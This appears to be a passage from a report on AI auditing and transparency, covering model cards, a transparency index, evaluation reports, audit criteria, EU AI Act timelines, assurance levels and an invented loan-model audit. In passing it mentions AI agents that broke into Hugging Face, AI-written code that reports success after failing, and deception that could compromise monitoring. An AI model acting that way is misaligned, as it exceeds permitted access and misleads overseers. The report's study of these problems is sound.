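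The results developers did publish tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide failures in small groups. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 900 younger patients but only 60% of 100 older ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, and a reader who sees only that figure has no reason to check the older patients.

Model cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. But many still contain little of what an auditor needs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined 97,940 AI bills of materials (structured lists of a model's components and properties) generated from Hugging Face's model pages. On average, they covered 19.5% of the expected model-card information, the lowest share of any category.

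*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards, compared with Liang and colleagues' 15.4%. The difference isn't good evidence of improvement, because *Atlas* used a much smaller sample and rated the content of each card rather than searching for sections. Only about 60% of the 100 cards described uses the model was unsuitable for.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

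A foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that people can adapt to many purposes. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a way to score the companies that develop these models on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator it meets, such as disclosing the size of its model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, partly with the help of an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add information, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

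| Edition | Companies | Main source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public information that the researchers collected | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, public information on six | 41 | 95 |

IBM had the highest score in 2025, and Midjourney and xAI had the lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models, such as data and computing power, averaging 9.2 of 34 points. They disclosed more about the models themselves (13.8 of 30) and about distribution and use (17.8 of 36).

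The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but this exaggerates how much companies changed. Four companies were new to the index, and they averaged only about 22 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points. Even those scores aren't directly comparable, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because in 2024 companies could earn points by publishing new information in their reports to the index.

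More direct evidence shows that some companies disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it gave no figure for its 2025 model. Amazon had promised to notify customers about new versions of its Titan models, but in 2025 it said that it doesn't publicly disclose how it manages versions of its Nova models. Amazon's change matters more to an auditor, who may need to know whether a failure began with a new version. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project.

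### Which indicators would help an auditor

The index covers many public interests, including working conditions, competition and the environment, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company has disclosed what an auditor needs. Five indicators show the difference:

| Indicator | Main use to an auditor | Reason | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Finding a failure | A model may have memorised the answers and do worse on new questions | 0 of 13 |
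| Code and prompts for repeating capability tests | Finding a failure | An auditor can check the results and try variations | 2 of 13 |
| Other models from which the developer derived this one | Explaining a failure | The model may have inherited the fault | 7 of 13 |
| Log of changes to the model | Explaining a failure | An auditor can check whether the failure began after a change | 13 of 13 |
| Provider of the computing power used for training | Neither | The provider's name rarely indicates where or why a model fails | 9 of 13 |

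The other indicators fall into roughly the same groups. Those on risk tests, researchers' access and user feedback mostly help people find failures, while those on data sources, data processing and training stages mostly help explain them. Indicators on training costs, carbon emissions, data workers' pay and the company's organisation chart usually do neither. Some indicators help with both. For example, an auditor who knows that a model's training data contained little Danish has a reason to test it in Danish and a possible explanation if it does badly.

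This sorting can change which of two companies looks more transparent. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, scored 72 overall, and Anthropic scored 46. Writer got all nine points for computing resources, where Anthropic got none. But Anthropic scored higher on risks (three of five points to Writer's two) and on measures against them (four of five to Writer's two). Writer did better on data sources and on monitoring after release, so neither company was ahead on everything an auditor might need.

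Companies publish test results much more often than the information needed to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed evaluations of their model's capabilities, but none measured and disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and that 300 of them were in the training data. A model that memorised those 300 answers and gets 60% of the others right will score 72%. A reader who takes that score as the model's accuracy on new questions will expect 28 errors per 100 questions instead of 40.

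### What evaluation reports leave out

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined how well evaluators report their own work. They chose 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations, and rated nine aspects of each report. A report scored 0 if it omitted the aspect, 1 if it covered it minimally and 2 if it covered it comprehensively:

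| Aspect | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, such as funding and how someone chose the evaluators | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access or resources, and only 3 covered integrity. These omissions make it hard to interpret a report that found no problems. The AuditBench experiments showed that the same agent can find far more planted behaviours with one set of tools than with another, so a clean result is stronger evidence if the evaluators had the more effective tools. Readers can't tell which tools the evaluators had unless the report lists them.

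None of the reports gave criteria for when its findings would become out of date, such as further training, a change to a component or a new use. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's routing fault worse when it changed how it distributed requests. If an evaluation of Claude had listed changes to the serving system as a reason to retest, that change would have prompted a new test.

Staufer and colleagues rated how thoroughly evaluators reported their work, not how well they did it. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and explaining why. This disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't make the findings more reliable. Readers also often can't verify a report's claims about access or funding.

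The sample ends in February 2025, and more recent reports may be better. For example, Wijk and colleagues' report on the Hugging Face attack covered the investigators' access and the terms they worked under.

### Whether better documentation exposes failures

None of these surveys tested whether people find failures sooner, or explain them better, in well-documented models, though it seems plausible. Liang and colleagues came closest to an experiment on the effects of documentation. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, and compared these models with 92 similar ones. Average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% in one group of 16 models. In the other 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison models. The researchers measured only downloads, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone used the new cards to avoid or discover a failure.

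*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found a weak positive correlation between the completeness of a model's card and the model's performance. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that documentation helps people find failures, because careful developers may both write better cards and build better models.

Counting reported failures would be misleading too, because popular models tend to have both longer cards and more users to notice mistakes. Suppose two models each fail once in 1,000 uses and users report 1% of failures. If people use the first model a million times and the second 10,000 times, they will report about ten failures of the first and probably none of the second, whatever the cards contain.

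Researchers could avoid this problem by running an experiment with planted faults. They could give all auditors the same faulty and sound models, and randomly choose which auditors also receive accurate documents. They could then compare the two groups' detection rates, false-alarm rates, speed and ability to predict when each failure will recur. Until someone does this, the case for documentation rests mostly on individual investigations, such as that of Zech and colleagues, who used the hospitals' pneumonia rates to design their experiment.

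### Completed forms and testable limits

A developer can fill in every section of a form without telling an auditor anything useful. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) found that some model cards on Hugging Face were barely modified copies of other cards. In Liang and colleagues' sample, 85% of the sections on environmental impact matched the template of a tool that builds models and writes part of the card automatically. Such a section may contain a correct figure, but the section's presence doesn't show that the developer investigated anything.

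The index has had similar problems. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, such as describing a language model's capability as "text generation". They made several indicators stricter in 2025, but a company can now also get a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming the organisation that has it. This seems fair to the company and gives an auditor someone to ask, though the information is still missing.

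Supporters of documentation can reply that nobody can call a behaviour a failure without knowing what the system is required to do, and under what conditions. If a summarisation program ignores the last ten pages of a document, that could be a fault or a known limit. Liang and colleagues quote a model card warning that the model may leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens. A user who reads this can avoid long documents, and an auditor who finds omissions in the summary of a document under that limit knows that the warning doesn't explain them.

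This is a good argument for stating specific limits, but not for completing forms in general. Liang and colleagues also quote the limitation that a model "may not generalize well for all use cases". No test result could contradict that, and it doesn't help anyone decide what to test. Disclaimers can also be so broad that hardly any mistake counts as a failure. Among the 100 most popular cards, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, a category that includes statements that a model is "not intended for production".

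Requirements can also come from outside the developer. A hospital can decide how many sepsis cases it is willing to miss, and a law can require certain tests or documents. OpenAI could tell without a model card that its agents shouldn't have broken into Hugging Face. Stated limits matter most where a reasonable person couldn't otherwise tell whether an output was wrong. For example, if a developer states that it has tested a pneumonia classifier only on adults at two hospitals, a children's hospital would know to run its own tests first.

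## Criteria proposed for an audit, and the evidence for each

A hospital that runs its own tests still has to decide what to measure and which results are good enough. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers have proposed many criteria for audits. Most concern whether someone has taken a particular step, such as keeping a log or explaining an output, and few concern how many failures an auditor would find as a result.

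### Requirements for robustness audits

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, collected requirements from earlier research and asked practitioners to rate them. Their search returned 2,890 records. They kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them, covering matters such as the auditor's independence, the quality of test data and the content of the final report. In July and August 2026, 128 people rated each requirement on a five-point scale, and 81.20% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents pointed out that nothing on the list covered models, data and services from other companies. The researchers added a 44th requirement to cover these, but nobody has rated it.

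Five requirements fall under model auditability. Auditors should test the model under defined kinds of stress, state what the model is for, and use explanations where they help answer the audit's question. They should also investigate which learned patterns cause a failure, and check whether changes to training have made the model more robust.

Explanations can be unstable or misleading, so auditors shouldn't treat them as proof of what caused a failure. Any claim about the cause needs support from tests, such as the marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues.

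The ratings measure support for the requirements but don't show that audits built this way find more failures, as Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge. They are also little help in choosing between requirements, because agreement was high for all, from 71.88% to 88.28%. The highest figure was for making audit tools compatible with a company's existing systems, which is convenient but has little to do with finding faults.

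The respondents were also fairly inexperienced. About 81% had less than roughly three years of experience assessing robustness, and only 42 of the 128 had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. The researchers invited 1,720 people, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Some of the final wording differs from what survey respondents rated. One requirement they rated was to "apply" training methods that improve robustness. A respondent objected that the list confused auditing with engineering, and in the final version, auditors must assess whether such methods work. The new wording is better, but the 73.44% agreement was for the old wording.

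The 44 requirements do not include measuring how many known faults an auditor's methods find. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest a useful experiment in which several auditors assess the same system with or without the requirements. If some of the systems contained planted faults, the experiment could also show whether the requirements help auditors detect faults.

### Principles, levels and catalogues

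The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. The first three are that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, and that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was built for and only when its confidence in its output is high enough.

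NIST's third principle concerns explicability and its fourth concerns detectability, but NIST sets no scores or thresholds for either, so an auditor has to supply the tests. Schuster and Boge's criteria for consistent explanations could screen out some bad explanations, but a consistent one can still be wrong.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international association of engineers, defines levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, that an auditor can check. It covers autonomous systems, such as robots and medical diagnosis programs, and sets levels for several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A system reaches one of the levels for users if it can explain what it has just done when a user asks. A higher level also requires it to answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

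Setting separate levels for each group fits the working definition of epistemic transparency, which always specifies to whom a system is transparent. A system might rate highly for users and poorly for investigators. But the levels mainly record which kinds of explanation a system offers. A robot that confidently gives the wrong reason for stopping still offers an explanation, so an auditor would have to check its answers against its behaviour.

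ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard from 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, including its context of use, models and data. A shared vocabulary makes it easier for a hospital, for example, to request information and compare two suppliers' replies. The standard doesn't include a score for transparency or a test of whether the information is correct.

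*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, takes a more procedural approach. It covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. One includes transparency for experts, transparency for users and auditability as separate risk areas. Another includes robustness, uncertainty estimation and the interception of a model's errors.

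For each area, people analyse the risks, set objectives, choose criteria for meeting them and document the measures they have taken. An overall assessment of the area follows. A hospital might set the objective that its physicist can find out which parts of an X-ray affect a score. The criterion might be that she correctly predicts the effect of at least 16 of 20 changes to the images, and the measures might include software for making those changes. (These figures are only an illustration.)

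This flexibility is justified because, as Poretschkin and colleagues point out, a program that analyses job applications needs different criteria from one that inspects car bodies. But two hospitals could follow the same procedure and set very different standards. One might require 16 correct predictions and the other accept a written description of the software, so a reader would need to see the chosen criteria as well as the verdict.

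### Criteria with a verdict

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes the *criterion audit*, which borrows from financial auditing. An independent auditor checks a system against public criteria derived from a law or standard. Each criterion must be clear enough for the auditor to decide whether the evidence satisfies it, and the system must satisfy all of them to comply.

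The auditor first learns how the system works and what the law covers. The developer then submits documents, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion. Next the auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching the developer repeat a calculation. Finally the auditor publishes a verdict on each criterion and the overall result. Auditors can also test the system themselves, which takes more work but makes it harder for a developer to get approval on paperwork alone.

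The framework's main example is New York City's law on hiring tools. Its 14 main criteria include defining the tool and the dataset, disclosing impact ratios, naming someone responsible for bias and completing a risk assessment. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.6.

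None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, so a company could meet the disclosure criterion by publishing a ratio of 0.6, even though that result might worry a regulator. This is a reasonable way to check compliance with a disclosure law, but readers could easily mistake a pass for evidence that the tool treats people fairly.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, applies pass-or-fail criteria to computer code. He defines *failure truthfulness* as the property that a system's visible outputs accurately represent whether it has succeeded or failed internally. A program lacks this property if it reports "ok" after the database rejects a patient's record it tried to save. Ordinary tests may never reveal the problem, because the program works normally whenever the database does.

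AIRA has 15 checks, including whether code reports success after a failure, ignores errors too broadly or presents degraded results as normal. Each check receives PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Software automates 13 of them, and the other two need a human reviewer. Where safety depends on the code, Parris recommends treating UNKNOWN as a provisional failure. This rule makes sense for audits in general because it stops missing evidence from counting in a system's favour.

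Parris compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files, matched by programming language and size. A scanner reported 415 serious problems in the AI files and 231 in the human-written files. It reported more in the AI files in all three languages he tested.

These figures count suspicious patterns, and nobody confirmed how many were real defects. There may be a good reason for a program to continue after an error. Parris also didn't match the two sets of files by purpose, so they may differ in that respect. He suggests that AI systems learn to write such code because human raters penalise visible crashes, but testing this would require comparing models before and after training on human feedback.

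The lack of confirmed defects matters even more in another of his experiments. A language model passed two files on every check that the scanner had failed them on, seven for one file and eight for the other. Parris interprets this as evidence that the language model overlooks concealed failures, but the scanner could also have raised false alarms. Planting known errors in otherwise sound code would distinguish the two explanations.

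### Scores for a language model's answers

Lucas and colleagues propose numerical measures in LLM-FACETS. Besides displaying token probabilities, their software can score systems that answer questions from retrieved documents:

- *Faithfulness* is how far the documents support the claims in the answer. (Elsewhere, the word usually describes whether an explanation reports what produced the output.)
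- *Answer relevance* is whether the answer addresses the question.
- *Context relevance* is whether the retrieved documents bear on the question.

Together these scores can help locate a failure. If the documents are relevant but support only three of an answer's five claims, the language model probably added the other two. If the documents are irrelevant, the search is more likely at fault. But an answer that accurately repeats an outdated document can still get a perfect faithfulness score.

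Some of these scores come from language models acting as judges, which also make mistakes. Lucas and colleagues cite a study in which the order of two answers shifted a judge's preference by 5 to 15 percentage points. Their software can combine several judges to reduce such biases, but this won't remove a bias the judges share.

Eighteen of the metrics were checked against established software. This is good evidence that the program calculates the metrics correctly, but not that a low score reliably identifies a wrong answer. An auditor would need to know how many errors each metric catches, and at what false-alarm rate, on the kind of documents the system will use.

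### Levels of assurance

IEEE's levels describe a system, while the levels in Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how far people can rely on an audit. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models. Their cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main access | What auditors may still miss |
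|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, token probabilities, some internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
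| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They also want every finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire when any of them no longer holds. This would fill a gap that Staufer and colleagues found in evaluation reports.

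The levels help readers avoid giving a three-week test too much weight. Audits at the higher levels also cover the whole company, including internal models like the one behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

However, Brundage and colleagues use each level's access and methods to infer what it can detect, without measuring detection rates. There is reason for caution, because white-box tools made success less likely for some groups of models in the AuditBench experiments. Higher levels mainly address the possibility that a company is hiding something, but an honest company can have a fault that neither it nor its auditors know how to find. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses unknown to the whole industry could survive an AAL-3 audit.

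Researchers could test the scale by planting the same faults in several models and giving comparable teams the access allowed at each level. If AAL-2 teams found no more faults than AAL-1 teams, the extra access might still reveal dishonesty, but it would be weak evidence that the model worked properly.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three articles bear directly on detecting and explaining failures:

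- Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
- Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs. Their instructions must cover accuracy, known limits and foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance.
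- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects. The instructions must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them.

The articles set no minimum detection rate and no limit on how much a system's accuracy may fall under new conditions. Article 13 also mainly concerns the organisation that uses a system. A bank may be able to interpret a credit score well enough to use it, while an outside investigator still lacks the records to explain a mistake. Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches of the obligations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but that the Act is not a working specification for an audit.

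The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Technical standards are supposed to make the general requirements specific. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially cited, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Until the EU cites them, no harmonised standard gives companies this presumption.

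Even then, developers can assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, without an outside auditor.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers models that people can adapt to many tasks. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the Act's obligations for such models. Those obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

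One chapter of the code includes a form for documenting the model's properties, training and intended uses. Another applies only to the most capable models. Their developers commit to testing them, usually with independent evaluators, and to reporting serious incidents. The first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days.

That deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer could take weeks to notice a failure, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, and still report on time. Auditors need to record time to detection separately from time to reporting.

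### Seven criteria and their evidence

The proposals are broad, but an auditor needs measures of results to tell whether people can detect and explain failures. The following table lists measures from the experiments, investigations and surveys, along with the access an auditor needs to use each one. "Strength of evidence" means how well existing research supports using the measure to judge epistemic transparency.

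| Criterion | Measure | Access needed | Strength of evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on planted faults | Share of planted faults that the auditor finds, with a confidence interval | Someone must be able to alter copies of the system; the auditor may need only black-box access | Strong for faults like those planted, as in Liu and Yang's experiment; weak for others | Planted faults can be easier or harder to find than natural ones |
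| False alarms | Share of sound systems or outputs that the auditor or monitor flags | Copies without planted faults, or outputs with known correct answers | Moderate, because many experiments include few sound models | When failures are rare, even a low rate can produce mostly false alarms |
| Signal under distribution shift | Detection and false-alarm rates before and after conditions change | Outputs, warning signals and correct answers from both conditions | Strong evidence that confidence can become less reliable; weak evidence for predicting by how much | A signal may survive the shift tested and fail under another |
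| Correctness of the named cause | Share of correct predictions about when the failure recurs, or the effect of a repair on new cases | Control over inputs; sometimes training data or code | Moderate, with convincing individual cases such as the marker swap | A repair can remove one symptom, or one of several causes |
| Time to detection | Time from the first failure to the first signal, a correct explanation and an end to the failure | Logs and incident records | Weak, because it comes from a few incidents | Failures that nobody noticed are missing |
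| Sufficiency of records | Share of randomly chosen cases that an outsider can reconstruct and confirm from another source | Outside-the-box | Weak, because it comes from individual investigations | A complete log can contain false entries |
| Stated limits | Share of limits specific enough to test, and how many of those prove correct | Documents and black-box access | Weak, because surveys have measured only whether documents mention limits | A broad disclaimer can excuse almost any failure |

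Detection and false-alarm rates have the best experimental support, so together they should count most when an auditor claims to have found nothing wrong. When the auditor claims to have explained a failure, correct predictions about new cases should count most.

The evidence for the last three criteria is weaker, but they are still necessary because the other measures depend on records and stated limits. The weaker evidence is a reason to test these criteria on samples instead of accepting the existence of a log or document as proof that they are met.

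Auditors also need to choose thresholds in advance. A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a film recommender, where someone can ignore a mistaken warning, but far too high for a system that stops a factory at every alarm. The table leaves these decisions to the people who would be affected by missed failures and false alarms.

### An imaginary loan-scoring model

The bank in this example and all the numbers are imaginary. The bank's program estimates the risk that an applicant won't repay a loan, and then approves or refuses the application. If the model is uncertain, the program refers the application to a loan officer instead. The bank counts a decision as a failure if a panel of experienced loan officers with the full file would reverse it.

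The bank developed the model using salaried applicants and later began lending to self-employed people. On 1 March, a software update introduced a fault. If the tax office's database doesn't respond, the program fills in the median salary and continues as if it had verified the applicant's income. This happens mostly with self-employed applicants.

| Criterion | Illustrative result |
|---|---|
| Detection rate on planted faults | The auditor finds the fault in 17 of 20 altered copies of the model (85%) |
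| False alarms | The auditor reports a serious fault in 3 of 20 unaltered copies (15%) |
| Signal under distribution shift | Referrals catch 42 of 60 wrong decisions about salaried applicants (70%) and 45 of 150 about self-employed applicants (30%) |
| Correctness of the named cause | Entering the correct incomes reduces wrong decisions about self-employed applicants from 150 to 69 |
| Time to detection | 19 days to the first complaint, 74 days to a correct explanation and 81 days to a repair |
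| Sufficiency of records | The auditor can recalculate 98 of 100 scores, but the recorded income is wrong in 31 of the 100 cases |
| Stated limits | 4 of 10 limits are specific enough to test, and 3 of those 4 prove correct |

The 85% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. Planting about 50 faults would narrow the margin to roughly ten percentage points either way. More importantly, the auditor planted all 20 faults in the model, while the bank's real fault is in the program that supplies the model with data, so the detection rate doesn't indicate whether the auditor would have found the real fault.

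The referral results come from 1,000 applicants in each group. Among salaried applicants, the program also refers 58 of the 940 whose decisions are right, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Among self-employed applicants, it refers 75 of 850, or about 9%. The signal is worse for self-employed applicants because it misses a larger share of wrong decisions and raises more false alarms. It misses many of the wrong decisions because the median salary makes those applicants look ordinary, so the model's uncertainty stays low.

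The auditor suspects that missing incomes are causing the errors and predicts that wrong decisions will be concentrated among applicants without a verified income. Of the 1,000 self-employed applicants, 300 have no verified income, and 105 of the decisions about them are wrong (35%). Of the decisions about the other 700, 45 are wrong (about 6%). This supports the explanation, but people without a verified income might be harder to assess for other reasons.

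Entering the correct incomes is a better test. Wrong decisions among the 300 applicants fall from 105 to 24, while the 45 among the other applicants stay the same. The missing incomes therefore account for 81 of the 150 failures. They are an important cause, but the auditor would be wrong to attribute all the bank's errors to them.

The log is complete but misleading because it records the median salary as the applicant's own. Recalculating a score from the log therefore gives the same result and appears to confirm it. The auditor discovers the false entries only by comparing the log with tax records. One of the stated limits, that the program refers every application whose income it can't verify, is incorrect.

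This bank could do well on a checklist because it keeps logs, publishes limits and has people review uncertain cases. Averaging the seven results would also be misleading, because strong performance on planted faults would partly offset the poor warning signal for self-employed applicants. A useful report would give the results separately and recommend immediate action, such as sending all applications without a verified income to a loan officer until engineers repair the program.

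### Who should set the criteria

If the bank chose its own criteria, it could test only salaried applicants and leave out the referral rate for everyone else. An independent board could require results for every group the bank lends to. It could also make audits comparable by setting how auditors calculate and report each measure.

Auditors need to be independent because the company being audited usually pays them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes *opinion shopping*, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give a favourable verdict. Auditors who set stricter standards than the law requires may then lose customers. The paper also warns that companies may shape the standards to suit themselves.

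Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards. The criterion audit allows the audited company to pay for the audit if there are strong safeguards, but Brundage and colleagues want someone else to pay at AAL-3.

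The main objection to a board is that when criteria are fixed, a company that knows exactly what an auditor will check can improve those results without making other failures easier to find. A developer might train its model to pass a published set of 20 tests, or write ten precise limits that nobody needs. Fixed criteria can also become outdated, for example when a new model writes down less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did.

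Several respondents in Owotogbe and colleagues' survey wanted common terms and measures but opposed making every auditor use the same tools. Brundage and colleagues likewise want a standard process in which auditors can choose methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected. This flexibility answers part of the objection, but it also makes it easier for a lenient auditor to avoid difficult tests.

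An AI standards board could reduce that risk by keeping the measures the same and changing the test material. Medical laboratories already undergo something similar, called proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends them samples whose contents it knows and checks their results. The board could keep a private collection of faulty and sound systems, send some to each auditor and publish the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates. It would need to replace the faults regularly and include some found in real systems.

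Auditors might still work harder on the board's systems than on a customer's. The board could make this more difficult by having willing companies pose as customers and commission audits of some of its systems. This would cost more, and it would work only if auditors couldn't tell these commissions from real ones.
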